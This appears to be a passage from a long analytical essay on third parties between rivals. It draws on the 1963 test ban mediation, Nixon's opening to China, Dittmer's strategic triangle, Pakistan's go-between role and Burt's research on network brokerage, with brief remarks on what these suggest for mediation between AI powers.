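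Both superpowers claimed to accept the memorandum as a basis for talks. In the test ban sub-committee of the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, the Soviet delegate accused the West of trying to bend it to fit old positions. A few meetings later, a Western delegate replied that Soviet comments depressed him more the more he looked at them, and asked when Moscow had shown any willingness to negotiate on it. Sir Michael Wright of Britain was more hopeful, telling the full conference that the gap was narrow and that the memorandum should provide the bridge.

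The American delegation's cable shows that it thought its approach would work as long as the Soviets stayed rigid. If the Soviets produced a draft treaty that claimed to carry out the memorandum, the Americans would be "in difficult position" and would need new instructions. The delegation added that any new American move should be related to the eight-nation plan "at least superficially". Simmel expected rivals trying to win over a mediator to turn to objective arguments. The rivals in Geneva did want the approval of the eight, but much of their argument was about what the eight had meant.

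The vagueness was partly deliberate. A speaker in the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee reported that the sponsors had offered new ideas to restart the talks, not a complete blueprint. The vagueness made it easy for both sides to welcome the memorandum, but it left their original question unresolved. The commission might have been more useful on technical matters. Independent scientists could have found the Air Force's earthquake error sooner if the Air Force had shown them its figures.

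In their April 1963 letter, Kennedy and Macmillan credited the neutral nations with one practical idea, a quota of inspections covering several years, which each side could use more flexibly than an annual quota. American and Soviet scientists had also discussed it. The letter gave no figure, but *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a press report in Papers Past, said its sources believed the quota was 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. That would have brought the West close to the Soviet figure of three a year.

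### Messages through private hands

Private contacts also produced technical ideas. In September 1962, at a Pugwash conference, where scientists from both blocs met unofficially, American and Soviet participants backed the use of automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes". Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that this was encouraging. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, told Kennedy that the boxes could not replace inspections because too little was known about Soviet earthquakes. Kennedy refused to rely on the two or three stations Khrushchev had in mind.

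Direct talks then led to a serious misunderstanding. Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had two informal conversations with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. The Soviets came away believing that the United States would accept two to four inspections a year. Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten, of which only two had to be in areas with few earthquakes, and his aide confirmed this. On 19 December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to accept what he took to be Dean's offer. Kennedy replied that there had been no such offer.

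Norman Cousins, editor of the *Saturday Review* and a leading campaigner against nuclear tests, had seen Khrushchev a few days earlier. He was in Moscow on an errand for the Vatican, and Kennedy had asked him to tell Khrushchev that Washington wanted a test ban. Cousins later described the trip to the US Secretary of State, Dean Rusk. Rusk's note, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*, records a warning from a Soviet contact, Zhukov, that Khrushchev "has to have some results for his policy". Zhukov also said that Soviet leaders felt hoodwinked over the three inspections. Washington therefore learned how much the misunderstanding had hurt Khrushchev at home.

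In April 1963 Cousins went back, again at Kennedy's request, and found Khrushchev angry and suspicious. Wittner's *Looking Back*, drawing on Cousins's own book, reports that after six hours Khrushchev accepted that the dispute had been "an honest misunderstanding". Kennedy also used that phrase to make the same case in a private letter, *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, which the Soviet ambassador received in Washington on 11 April. It is hard to say how much Cousins and the letter each contributed to the change in Khrushchev's mood.

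Cousins then urged Kennedy to give a major speech on peace and wrote a draft, which Kennedy's speechwriter used. Kennedy delivered the speech at American University on 10 June 1963, and Khrushchev called it the best by any president since Roosevelt. In it, Kennedy announced that he had already arranged talks in Moscow, so the speech cannot have brought them about, though it probably improved their chances. Wittner goes further and calls it the catalyst for the treaty. Pietrobon (2016), who used secret White House recordings to study Cousins's role, which he considers overlooked, still grants that Cousins "played only a small part".

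### A treaty without inspections

The Moscow talks opened on 15 July 1963. Khrushchev immediately ruled out any inspections, even the two or three he had accepted before. The negotiators dropped the complete ban and turned to a partial one that covered the atmosphere, outer space and underwater. They worked from a draft that the Americans and British had submitted in August 1962. Western governments had long favoured a partial ban as an alternative, according to ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomats' recollections. It needed no inspectors, because each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory.

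The negotiators settled the remaining disputes quickly. The United States gave up a clause allowing peaceful explosions after the Soviets agreed in exchange to accept a right to withdraw, and the Soviets stopped insisting on a non-aggression pact. The delegates initialled the text on 25 July, and the three foreign ministers signed it in Moscow on 5 August. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, call the treaty the first major formal arms control agreement between the two sides in the Cold War.

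The treaty ended atmospheric testing by all three signatories, which reduced fallout, but it did much less to slow the arms race. It also made underground tests routine, and that August American officials began preparing larger ones. The Moscow talks suggest that a mediator on AI should first look for limits that each side can check without entering the other's facilities, though such limits may leave out the activity that matters most.

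### How much the third parties contributed

None of the third parties supplied the compromise that ended the talks. Macmillan's annual quota, the eight nations' commission and the scientists' black boxes were all attempts to solve the inspection problem, which the treaty avoided. The partial ban was an American idea from 1959 that Macmillan had at first opposed and Khrushchev had repeatedly rejected.

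The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 mattered more than any third party, since it brought both leaders close to nuclear war, and both wrote of renewed work on arms control as it ended. But the crisis was not enough to produce an agreement. The two sides argued for months afterwards over whether there should be three inspections or seven, and the go-betweens were most useful during those months. Cousins helped repair a quarrel that could have ended the exchange, and Macmillan helped bring about the mission to Moscow. They probably made an agreement come sooner. It is impossible to say whether it would have come without them, but both leaders had strong reasons of their own to want one, and Simmel thought a mediator needed the parties to have such reasons.

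Those reasons had much to do with countries outside the talks. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and he worried most about China. The Soviets feared a West German bomb. Averell Harriman, who led the American team in Moscow, believed that Khrushchev also wanted to isolate China as the one country refusing to cooperate. Harriman was an American judging Soviet motives, but the Chinese saw the Soviet role in much the same way. Kennedy had told Harriman to find out whether Moscow would consider joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme, but Khrushchev did not respond to the hints.

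France and China never signed the treaty, which both regarded as superpower hypocrisy. China exploded its first nuclear device in October 1964 and tested in the atmosphere until 1980. France continued atmospheric tests until the mid-1970s. The treaty eased relations between Washington and Moscow and deepened the split between Moscow and Beijing.

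## The United States between Moscow and Beijing, 1969–1981

The quarrel between Moscow and Beijing turned into fighting on their border in 1969. The United States was on bad terms with both at the time, but by the end of May 1972 President Nixon had visited both capitals and signed arms agreements in Moscow. This is the standard case of a great power in the rejoicing third's position. The US government has since declassified many of its records, so researchers can check what the United States gained and what it gave up.

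### The border clashes of 1969

On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops fired on a Soviet patrol at Zhenbao, an island in the Ussuri River, and killed about 50 Soviet soldiers. According to *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001), the Chinese apparently started the fight in response to earlier Soviet provocations. The two armies fought again on 15 March, and in August they had a particularly bloody clash on the Xinjiang border, far to the west.

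That month Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working under diplomatic cover, asked a State Department official how Washington would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear weapons facilities. Harriman had hinted at something similar in Moscow in 1963. The State Department considered Davydov's question a "curiosity", but Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that the Soviets would not ask such a thing lightly.

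American officials and advisers disagreed over whether a Sino-Soviet war would help the United States. William Hyland, a Soviet specialist on Kissinger's staff, wrote that a limited one would be "by no means a disaster for the US" and might solve the problem of Chinese nuclear weapons. Academic consultants to the State Department expected a war to destabilise Asia and Europe, and worried that Beijing would suspect Washington of colluding with Moscow. Allen Whiting, a China scholar who briefed Kissinger that August, also feared a Soviet attack but saw an opportunity in the crisis, because China now needed the United States as a counterweight.

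Nixon already wanted to approach China before the border clashes. According to the State Department's summary of its records, he ordered officials within days of taking office to encourage speculation about better relations, and on 5 February 1969 he commissioned a review of China policy. E-International Relations' *Nixon's Opening to China*, an essay sceptical of the strategy, reports that on 1 February he had told Kissinger to plant the idea privately to alarm Moscow. Kissinger's memoirs, excerpted in Time's *The China Connection*, describe the border fighting as the opportunity to act on an existing idea.

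Some Chinese leaders had similar ideas. Mao Zedong had asked four marshals to report on world politics, and two of them proposed playing "the card of the United States" against Moscow. Burr (2002), drawing on the historian Chen Jian's work, remarks that American policymakers rarely understand that other countries may be using them against a rival.

### From the secret trip to the Moscow summit

Nixon sent messages to Beijing through Paris, Warsaw, Romania and Pakistan. The Pakistani channel led to a secret visit by Kissinger, who was in Beijing from 9 to 11 July 1971, according to the USC U.S.-China Institute. He returned with an agreement that Nixon would also visit.

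Taiwan was the main obstacle. Washington still recognised the Nationalist government there as the government of China, and kept troops on the island. Kissinger told Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, that the United States was not advocating two Chinas, or one China and one Taiwan. He also promised to withdraw two-thirds of the American forces once the Vietnam War ended. Only then did Zhou say he was hopeful about diplomatic relations. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that they had mentioned Taiwan only briefly in that session, but Burr found that it took up about nine of the record's 46 pages.

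Nixon went to China in February 1972. The two governments issued the Shanghai Communiqué, which set out shared principles and left the dispute over Taiwan deliberately ambiguous. In Moscow that May, Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed a treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles and an interim agreement freezing the number of long-range missile launchers.

### Dittmer's strategic triangle

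The political scientist Lowell Dittmer based a general theory on this episode. In *The Strategic Triangle* (1981), he says that three powers form a strategic triangle if each recognises the importance of all three and the relationship between any two depends on each one's relationship with the third. He sets aside domestic politics and treats each state as a rational player to find out what behaviour a given arrangement rewards.

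Dittmer's model has three patterns. In a *ménage à trois*, all three parties are on good terms and each has the role of friend. In a stable marriage, two partners are friendly with each other and hostile to an outcast. In a romantic triangle, one party, the pivot, is on good terms with two others, often called the wings, who are hostile to each other. Dittmer describes the pivot as playing off two suitors. Later users of the model add a fourth pattern, in which all three are enemies.

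The pivot has the best position because each wing needs it as a counterweight and has to worry that it will move closer to the other. A simple score, which is not Dittmer's, makes the reasoning easier to check. A friendly tie counts +1 and a hostile tie −1. To get a party's score, add its own two ties and subtract the tie between the other two, on the assumption that a party gains when the others are at odds. In the summer of 1972, with American relations improving on both sides, the scores were:

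| Party | Its own ties | Tie between the other two | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (pivot) | +1 and +1 | −1 | 1 + 1 − (−1) = 3 |
| China (wing) | +1 and −1 | +1 | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 |
| Soviet Union (wing) | +1 and −1 | +1 | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 |

If Moscow and Beijing had made peace while both stayed friendly with Washington, each of the three would have scored 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, a loss of two points for the United States and a gain of two for each of the others. Without the subtraction, the United States scores 2 in both cases, so the pivot is better off than a friend only if the quarrel between the other two is itself worth something to it. In a later book, quoted in Defense.info's *China's Asia* (2020), Dittmer described the aim of the game as having as many positive triangles and as few negative ones as possible. On that rule alone, a three-way friendship ought to be at least as good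 as being the pivot.

The score also counts all friendly ties as equally warm and all quarrels as equally useful. A war between China and the Soviet Union would count the same as a hostile silence between them, though most of Nixon's advisers feared a war.

### What Washington gained and what it paid

After another trip to Beijing in February 1973, Kissinger assessed the gains for Nixon in a top secret *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*. He wrote that the United States and China had become "tacit allies", and that the opening had also brought "substantial dividends with Moscow", contrary to the predictions of almost all the experts on the Soviet Union. With care, he thought, Washington could "have our mao tai and drink our vodka too", because China had no real alternative to the United States as a counterweight and Moscow needed American cooperation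 in Europe and on economic matters.

American gains from China are easier to trace to the Sino-Soviet quarrel than American gains from Moscow. Zhou agreed to open a liaison office in Washington while Taiwan still had an embassy there, something China had always refused to do. China also stopped attacking the American security treaty with Japan, because it now saw Japan as a possible ally against the Soviet Union. Kissinger attributed his warm reception partly to China's growing preoccupation with the Soviet threat. He also cited the Vietnam settlement and the age of the Chinese leaders, who wanted to secure the relationship while they still could.

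Much of the harm from the American opening to Beijing fell on Taiwan. In October 1971 Kissinger was in Beijing while the UN General Assembly debated which government should hold China's seat. George H. W. Bush, then ambassador to the UN, was lobbying to keep Taiwan in and asked Nixon to change the date of the trip, but Nixon did not. The Assembly admitted Beijing and expelled Taiwan on 25 October, while Kissinger was on his way home. *Negotiating U.S.-Chinese Rapprochement* (Burr, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2002) suggests that Taiwan might have lost anyway, because Beijing had wide support among Third World delegations.

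In 1973 Kissinger promised Zhou that five air force squadrons, or about half of the 9,000 American military personnel on Taiwan, would leave within a year. He also promised full diplomatic relations with Beijing before the middle of 1976. He reported that Zhou had assured him in return that China did not intend to take the island by force. Zhou had actually said that China had no such plan "at the moment", and someone wrote "not so clear cut" on the memorandum. Kissinger admitted that Washington had "largely bought" China's public patience with private assurances. By June 1972 the United States had made enough promises to Beijing that the White House kept a secret checklist of them, which appears in the State Department's *Documents on China, 1969–1972*.

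The American opening to China also harmed other countries. Nixon gave Japan no advance notice of it, although the two allies had agreed to coordinate their China policies, and the surprise soured relations for years. In early 1973 Washington held up $30 million in food aid for Bangladesh until Kissinger had heard China's views.

It is harder to say what Washington gained from Moscow through the opening to China. The Soviet government agreed to the summit after learning of Kissinger's secret trip, and the Wilson Center's *New Evidence on Sino-Soviet Rapprochement*, which introduces translated Chinese documents, concludes that the opening greatly strengthened Washington's position against the Soviet Union. But the order of events also fits the explanation that the summit grew out of US-Soviet contacts already under way before the trip. A *Memorandum of Conversation* of 12 October 1971 records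 Kissinger reading the summit announcement to White House staff. The announcement said that exchanges about the summit had taken place over the past year, so they had begun before his July trip. Kissinger also sent the Chinese a message about an announcement on the strategic arms talks on 20 May 1971, seven weeks before he reached Beijing.

Soviet leaders also had their own reasons to limit nuclear weapons. At the 1971 party congress, Brezhnev dropped earlier calls to preserve Soviet superiority and asked for equal security, as Dittmer notes. The opening to China may have made Moscow more eager for a summit, but it probably did not create the Soviet interest in arms control.

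Nixon and Kissinger hoped that better relations with Moscow and Beijing would also isolate North Vietnam. On a White House tape of 14 February 1972, transcribed in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Kissinger says that Hanoi was terrified that Beijing and Moscow would not let it spoil their improving relations with Washington. He gives Hanoi's fear of American bombing as another reason for its interest in talks. He had also offered to meet the North Vietnamese negotiator in Beijing, but the Chinese had replied that they would not meddle in the war. The ceasefire of January 1973 helped relations with China at least as much as those relations had helped to bring it about. The Chinese had put off agreeing to Kissinger's next visit until the settlement was complete.

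### Did Washington deepen the split?

The split between China and the Soviet Union dated from the late 1950s. The United States did not create it and avoided inflaming it during the crisis of 1969. Burr reports that Zhou told the French ambassador he had noticed that Washington had not tried to worsen the tension. When the two powers opened border talks that autumn, these records contain no sign of an American attempt to disrupt them. Up to this point, Washington fits the definition of a rejoicing third.

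In August 1971, after Kissinger's secret trip to Beijing, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, said he suspected that Washington was giving China intelligence on the Soviet forces facing it. Kissinger told him he would never do anything so "amateurish", but he later passed such intelligence to Beijing. In October he told Zhou that Moscow wanted calm in Europe so that it could concentrate on "other areas", by which he meant China. His deputy, Alexander Haig, went to Beijing in January 1972, warned Zhou that Moscow was trying to encircle China, and offered him intelligence on the Soviet forces. Burr and colleagues describe Kissinger's talks as partly an effort to build up the perceived Soviet threat and so strengthen China's interest in the United States.

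Zhou objected to Haig's statement that China's "future viability" was an American interest, replying that a country relying on outsiders for its survival would be a protectorate or a colony. There is little evidence that the American warnings changed Chinese minds. By 1973 the Chinese leaders were the ones urging Washington to oppose the Soviet Union everywhere, and they thought Kissinger was too hopeful about Soviet intentions.

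Mao even suspected the United States of planning to profit from a Sino-Soviet war. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he told Kissinger that in both world wars the West had first pushed Germany to fight Russia, and suggested that the Americans might now like to see the Soviet army bogged down in China. Kissinger denied this, arguing that such a war would be uncontrollable and that even partial Soviet control of China would leave the United States isolated.

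This answer was self-interested and plausible. Washington benefited from hostility between Moscow and Beijing but would have had much to lose from a war between them. *"Playing a Game," Finding a "Lever"*, a chapter on Kissinger's private channel to Dobrynin, similarly concludes that triangular diplomacy was more an attempt to influence how Soviet and Chinese leaders saw things than a crude effort to play the two powers off against each other.

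Kissinger's plans offer the clearest evidence of divide and rule. He assumed that some Chinese officials preferred an accommodation with Moscow, and he wanted to strengthen their opponents before Mao and Zhou died. Political scientists would call this a wedge strategy, an effort to keep rivals from joining forces. The Sino-Soviet split predated this policy, but by 1973 Washington was helping to maintain it.

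### Leaning towards Beijing

The United States now had to explain each improvement in relations with one side to the other. Kissinger had warned Nixon that balancing the two would involve harder and harder choices, and Zhou had complained that the United States might be standing on China's shoulders to reach Moscow. The Soviets were proposing an agreement on nuclear war that they knew Beijing would hate. Kissinger thought they partly meant to embarrass him with the Chinese, and he delayed the agreement for almost a year before Nixon signed a version in June 1973.

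Washington later moved closer to Beijing while its relations with Moscow got worse. President Carter recognised the People's Republic on 1 January 1979 and ended formal relations with Taiwan. After the United States lost its listening posts near the Caspian Sea in the Iranian revolution, Deng Xiaoping, by then China's most powerful leader, suggested that the Americans could monitor Soviet missile tests from Chinese territory. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on the next arms treaty, SALT II, and in 1980 his administration began to allow sales of non-lethal military equipment to China. In June 1981 the Reagan administration said it would consider selling weapons as well.

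In Dittmer's terms, the romantic triangle had become a stable marriage, with the Soviet Union as the outcast. By the same scoring rule, the United States fell from 3 to 1 − 1 − (−1) = 1, while China rose from −1 to 1. Washington had lost the freedom to join either side, which Simmel thought a third party needed. It could hardly threaten to move closer to Moscow, and it wanted Chinese help against the Soviet Union almost as much as China wanted American help. In August 1982 Beijing obtained a statement from Washington that it intended to reduce arms sales to Taiwan gradually, and that autumn China resumed political talks with Moscow.

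The tilt towards China was only one reason for the change, and was partly a response to it. Dittmer notes that more accurate missiles had made each superpower fear that the other could destroy its land-based weapons in a first strike. This fear would have strained relations even if Washington had treated the two Communist powers alike. But the tilt left the United States with less to offer Moscow and less to withhold from Beijing.

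### What Pakistan got for carrying the messages

Pakistan was on good terms with both Washington and Beijing before they were speaking to each other. In the summer of 1969 Nixon asked Pakistan's military ruler, Yahya Khan, to pass a friendly message to China. In October Kissinger used the channel to say that American destroyers would stop patrolling the Taiwan Strait. In December the Pakistani ambassador told him that China had responded by releasing two captured American yachtsmen.

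The exchange was slow. Zhou sent an important message in December 1970, and the White House drafted an answer within days, but the Pakistanis did not deliver it in Beijing until 5 January. Zhou's reply reached Washington only on 27 April, when Kissinger was about to try going through an old friend in Paris instead. Yahya sometimes added his own comments, but the two governments made all the decisions. His role as mediator was very limited and depended mostly on discretion. Dawn's *Gastric diplomacy* calls him a go-between whom both sides trusted.

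Yahya also provided the cover for the secret trip. Kissinger flew to Pakistan and pretended to have dysentery, and Yahya invited him to rest for a day at a mountain resort. Almost nobody at the American embassy except the ambassador knew that Kissinger had gone to Beijing, according to the State Department's *South Asia Crisis, 1971*.

By then Pakistan was in a civil war over its eastern half, and India was moving towards intervention. Kissinger secretly favoured Pakistan over the objections of the CIA and the State Department. Washington provided military aid in secret and sent warships to the Indian Ocean. Burr and colleagues mention Pakistan's help with the messages as background, but Kissinger acted mainly because he believed that Moscow was backing India and wanted to show China that the United States would resist Soviet influence. He might well have supported Pakistan even if another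 country had carried the messages.

Despite this support, Pakistan lost the war to India in December 1971, East Pakistan became Bangladesh, and Yahya resigned. China did not fight for Pakistan either. Nixon called its behaviour "goddamn timid" and recalled that Zhou had promised in July not to stand idly by. In 1973 Kissinger told Zhou that Washington would supply spare parts and 300 armoured personnel carriers that Pakistan had already ordered, and would maintain or perhaps increase its $200 million in economic aid. Because Congress objected to further military help, he planned to encourage Iran and Turkey to provide it.

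Pakistan's influence as a go-between was brief because its success made it unnecessary. Within weeks of the secret trip, American and Chinese diplomats were meeting in Paris, and that channel largely replaced the Pakistani one, leaving Pakistan with no service to withhold from either power. It also could not have been the pivot in Dittmer's triangle, where a party counts only if its defection would affect the strategic balance, as Defense.info explains. *Pivot, Hedger, or Partner* (Wu, 2017) extends the theory to lesser powers caught between two great ones, which can become a pivot, side with one as a partner, or hedge by keeping ties with both and putting off a binding choice. A third AI pole that carried messages between Washington and Beijing would differ from Pakistan because its control over chips or another input would still matter to both after they began talking directly.

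## Brokerage across gaps in a network, 1989–2008

Sociologists have studied colleagues and companies that, like Pakistan, stand between two parties who cannot easily reach each other. When two parties are both connected to a third but not to each other, sociologists call the missing link a structural hole and the third party a broker. A broker can bring the two sides together or keep them apart, so Simmel's mediator and his rejoicing third are both brokers.

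The American sociologist Ronald Burt set out the idea in *Structural Holes* (1992), a book about competition. He borrowed the term *tertius gaudens* from Simmel and proposed a measure of how much a person's contacts constrain them. Simmel had relied on examples, but researchers could use Burt's measure to compare hundreds of people in one company and see whether the brokers did better.

### Information and control

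Burt thinks a broker gains information and control. The information benefit arises because people talk mostly within their own group. News goes round one group before it reaches the next, so someone with contacts in several groups hears more of it and hears it sooner. A broker learns more from two contacts who never talk to each other than from two who talk every day, because the latter mostly bring the same news. Burt (2000) points out in *The Network Structure of Social Capital* that the groups may know about each other but are busy with their own affairs.

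The control benefit comes from managing how the two sides deal with each other. The broker can decide whom to introduce and on what terms, behave differently toward each side, and pass on information that is accurate, vague or distorted. Neither Burt nor Simmel requires the two sides to be enemies. Burt attributes the tension between them to uncertainty. Nobody's demands have absolute authority, so the broker has room to negotiate.

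A broker who introduces the two contacts to each other immediately loses most of the control. The information advantage probably fades more slowly, because the groups behind the two contacts may still have little to do with each other. Information can also benefit everyone. In *Structural Holes and Good Ideas*, Burt (2004) describes the simplest act of brokerage as making each side aware of the other's interests and difficulties, which is close to what Simmel's mediator does. A broker can also carry a good practice from one group to another, notice a useful analogy between them, or combine their ideas into a new one, all without keeping the two sides apart.

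Some brokers keep the people they connect apart. Burt describes fieldwork by Finlay and Coverdill on headhunters, who recruit managers for companies. A headhunter has to satisfy the manager who is hiring, but the company also has a personnel department whose job is to recruit. Headhunters therefore practice a mild form of divide and rule by shielding the hiring manager from the personnel staff, then charging a fee to bridge the gap this opens inside the company.

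### Measuring the broker's position

Burt's measure, network constraint, is high when a person has few contacts or when the contacts are closely connected to each other. For a person *i* and one contact *j*, the formula is:

c_ij = (p_ij + Σ_q p_iq p_qj)²

Here p_ij is the share of *i*'s networking time and energy that goes to *j*. For each of *i*'s other contacts *q*, p_iq is the share that *i* gives to *q*, and p_qj is the share that *q* gives to *j*. Their product is the part of *i*'s effort that leads back to *j* through *q*, and Σ_q adds these products. Squaring the sum gives extra weight to any contact who dominates the network. Person *i*'s total constraint is the sum of c_ij over all contacts *j*.

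If a broker divides time equally between two people who never talk to each other, each p_ij is 0.5 and there are no indirect paths, so the broker's constraint is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Suppose the two contacts then form a link, and all three people divide their time equally. The broker spends half their time on the first contact, who spends half of theirs on the second, so a further 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 leads indirectly to the second contact. The same is true in the other direction. The broker's constraint more than doubles, to (0.5 + 0.25)² + (0.5 + 0.25)² = 1.125.

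| | Constraint when the two contacts have no link | Constraint when they have one |
|---|---|---|
| Broker | 0.5 | 1.125 |
| Each contact | 1 | 1.125 |

When the two contacts link, their own constraint scores rise slightly, from 1 to 1.125, so by this measure they have no reason to link. In the scoring of the 1972 triangle, by contrast, peace between Moscow and Beijing would have improved both their scores by two points. The results differ because constraint covers only how far a person's contacts can limit that person's options. It leaves out what two rivals gain by ending a dangerous quarrel, which could easily outweigh the small rise in constraint.

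Another American sociologist, James Coleman, thought that closed networks were often an advantage. In a group where everyone knows everyone, people hear about it when somebody cheats and can punish the cheat together, so it is less risky to trust each other. Members of such a group are highly constrained by the formula, but Coleman's argument implies that this constraint is why they can rely on one another. Burt later held that new value comes from holes, but that people often need a closed group to make use of it.

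Constraint also falls as the number of contacts rises. Someone with five unconnected contacts scores 5 × 0.2² = 0.2, compared with 0.5 for someone with two. A low score can therefore reflect how many contacts a person has as well as whether the person stands between them.

### Five kinds of broker

The constraint formula does not include group membership, which Gould and Fernandez had focused on in *Structures of Mediation* (1989). They considered a broker who receives something from one party and passes it to another. The three parties can be sorted into groups in five ways, and each gives the broker a different role.

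| Role | Who belongs to the same group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | All three | A minister carries a proposal between two colleagues in the same cabinet |
| Consultant | The two sides, but not the broker | An outside adviser carries offers between two partners in a law firm |
| Gatekeeper | The broker and the receiver | A president's science adviser decides which outside research the president sees |
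| Representative | The sender and the broker | An ambassador presents her government's offer abroad |
| Liaison | None of them | Pakistan carries an American message to China |

Gould and Fernandez also devised a way to count how often each party in a network plays each role, and to test whether that is more often than expected by chance. The roles suit different tasks. For example, the William T. Grant Foundation, an American research funder, argues that gatekeepers are well placed to filter information because they come from the same setting as the people who receive it.

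A broker's role depends on how the analyst draws the groups. In the test ban talks, Britain was a representative when it took joint Western offers to Moscow, since it belonged to the American alliance. If the groups were nuclear and non-nuclear states, Britain would have been a coordinator, because all three countries in the talks had the bomb. The role also doesn't determine how a broker behaves. A liaison may pass on messages faithfully or profit from changing them.

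### What brokers gained at work

In the 1992 book, Burt studied 284 managers at a large American high-technology company. Senior managers whose networks had more structural holes tended to win promotion earlier than their peers. But women, and men in junior posts, did better with a network built around one well-placed sponsor. Burt argued that colleagues did not yet fully accept them, so they had to borrow someone else's contacts.

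The 2004 study was larger and also examined the content of people's ideas. It covered the 673 managers who ran the supply chain of one of America's largest electronics companies in 2001. Burt asked them online whom they talked to about supply-chain issues and how often those people talked to each other, and 455 replied. He took data on pay, job evaluations and promotions from company records. He also rescaled constraint so that scores ran up to 100.

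The company's network had many gaps. Its 89 most senior supply-chain people had 514 connections among them, but only 15 directly linked managers in different business units. Most of the rest were within a unit or ran through headquarters.

Burt compared managers' pay after allowing for rank, job, age, education, business unit and location. Each extra point of constraint was associated with an annual salary about $688 lower among directors and vice presidents, and about $221 lower among senior managers. He found no reliable connection between constraint and pay in the lower ranks taken as a whole. He thinks brokerage matters more at the top because senior people largely define their own jobs and have to work out which projects are worth doing.

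Brokers at every rank, however, had better prospects of promotion. In the year after the survey, 42 per cent of the managers received a promotion or an above-average raise. In Burt's model, the chance was 68 per cent for a manager with a constraint of 10 and 28 per cent for one with a constraint of 100.

To find out whether brokers also had better ideas, Burt asked each manager for the one thing they would change about the supply chain. Two senior managers then rated the 455 answers from one to five without knowing who had written them. They could also dismiss an idea, for instance as too vague or, in one judge's words, "too whiny".

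| Constraint of the person with the idea | Average rating | Ideas that both judges dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 45 | 2.4 | 14% |
| 46 to 71 | 1.7 | 37% |
| 72 to 100 | 1.5 | 43% |

Age and education had no clear connection with the ratings once Burt allowed for constraint. One highly rated suggestion was to bring purchasing staff in while engineers were still drafting a proposal, before they had committed the company to an expensive supplier. Someone who knew both departments could plausibly think of this. But the judges each ran a large business unit and were already worried about coordination between units, so they may have favoured ideas that addressed that problem. Burt considered this possibility but doubted that it explained the result.

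### What a single survey cannot show

Most of this evidence is cross-sectional (it compares different people at about the same time), so it can't show that brokerage caused the success. Capable people may attract contacts from all over a company and also earn more. Success can also produce contacts. In the 2004 study, directors and vice presidents had 12.6 discussion partners on average, compared with 3.4 for managers in the lowest rank. The promotions came after the survey, so they could not have created the networks Burt measured, but the company may have been favouring the same people for years.

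Burt accepted part of this. He wrote that the association between networks and performance could not itself be causal because "networks do not act", and that evidence on how brokers benefit was not abundant. He tried to supply some in his 2004 study, but there he observed people's network positions and their ideas without tracing any piece of information from one to the other.

Laboratory experiments give better evidence of causation, at least for the control benefit. The experimenters decide who may trade with whom, so talent cannot explain who is in the middle. Burt reports that resources accumulate with the people whose partners have nobody else to trade with. Outside the laboratory, however, those partners can look for someone else.

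In *When Brokers May Not Work* (2007), Xiao and Tsui found the opposite pattern from Burt in four Chinese high-technology companies. They had expected China's collectivist culture to weaken the advantages of structural holes, and brokers to do worst in companies with a strong culture of mutual commitment, where colleagues share information anyway and resent anyone who tries to control it. Their results fitted both expectations. The stronger a company's culture of mutual commitment was, the more strongly structural holes were associated with lower pay and bonuses. The people who did well were "integrators", who brought colleagues together.

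Four companies are too few to separate the effect of Chinese culture from everything else about them, and the comparison with the West relies on other people's studies. The differences among the four are more informative, because all were in the same country and brokers still did worse in some than in others. This suggests that a broker's reward depends on the rules of the broker's group. The study was about colleagues' careers, so it is not evidence that the Chinese government dislikes go-betweens.

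### The joining third

The electronics company Burt studied paid brokers well, yet the holes between its units remained. When managers discussed their best idea with someone, they mostly chose a person already at the centre of their own circle. Burt concluded that they did this more to show competence and entertain familiar colleagues than to change how the company worked.

A year later, in *Social networks, the tertius iungens orientation, and involvement in innovation* (2005), David Obstfeld proposed a different kind of broker, the *tertius iungens*, or joining third, who introduces people who don't know each other or helps those who already know each other work together in a new way. Obstfeld thought that a network full of holes was good for finding ideas but bad for carrying them out, because turning an idea into a product requires the support of people with different interests and no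 habit of cooperating.

He studied the engineering division of a car manufacturer, using fieldwork and a survey. To measure how inclined people were to join others, he asked how far they agreed with six statements about their own behaviour, such as introducing two people who might benefit from meeting or pointing out common ground between people who saw an issue differently. People with higher scores were more involved in the division's innovations. So were people with dense networks and those who knew more about what went on elsewhere in the company.

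Burt and Obstfeld measured different outcomes, which may explain why Obstfeld's result for dense networks seems to contradict Burt's. Burt's judges rated an idea on paper, while Obstfeld looked at who took part in making something new. Burt had himself described Reagans and Zuckerman's study of 223 corporate research units. The most productive units had members who came from widely different cohorts of employees and talked to each other a lot. They could draw on varied contacts outside the unit and still agree on what to do inside it.

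Obstfeld's scale records how people describe themselves, which may differ from how many introductions they make. The study also measures involvement in innovation rather than profit, so it does not show that joining people is more profitable than playing them off against each other. It does show that a broker who closes a hole can stay central to what follows. Some joiners make an introduction and step back, as Pakistan more or less did, but others go on coordinating the people they brought together, who may continue to need them.

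Speed may matter as well. Simmel thought mediation needed time and leisure. In *Connecting and Creating*, Obstfeld, Bizzi and Kauppila (2021) found that employees who connected people and their ideas tended to be more creative, but warned that hurried decisions by top managers could hinder this.

### How brokers lose their advantage

A broker's connections can lapse. In *Bridge Decay* (2002), Burt followed the working relationships of 345 bankers over four years. About nine in ten bridges, the relationships that spanned structural holes, disappeared from one year to the next. If that rate stayed constant, only one in a hundred would last two years. Many probably ended because a deal was finished, since the data recorded frequent and substantial business between colleagues, not whether they liked each other.

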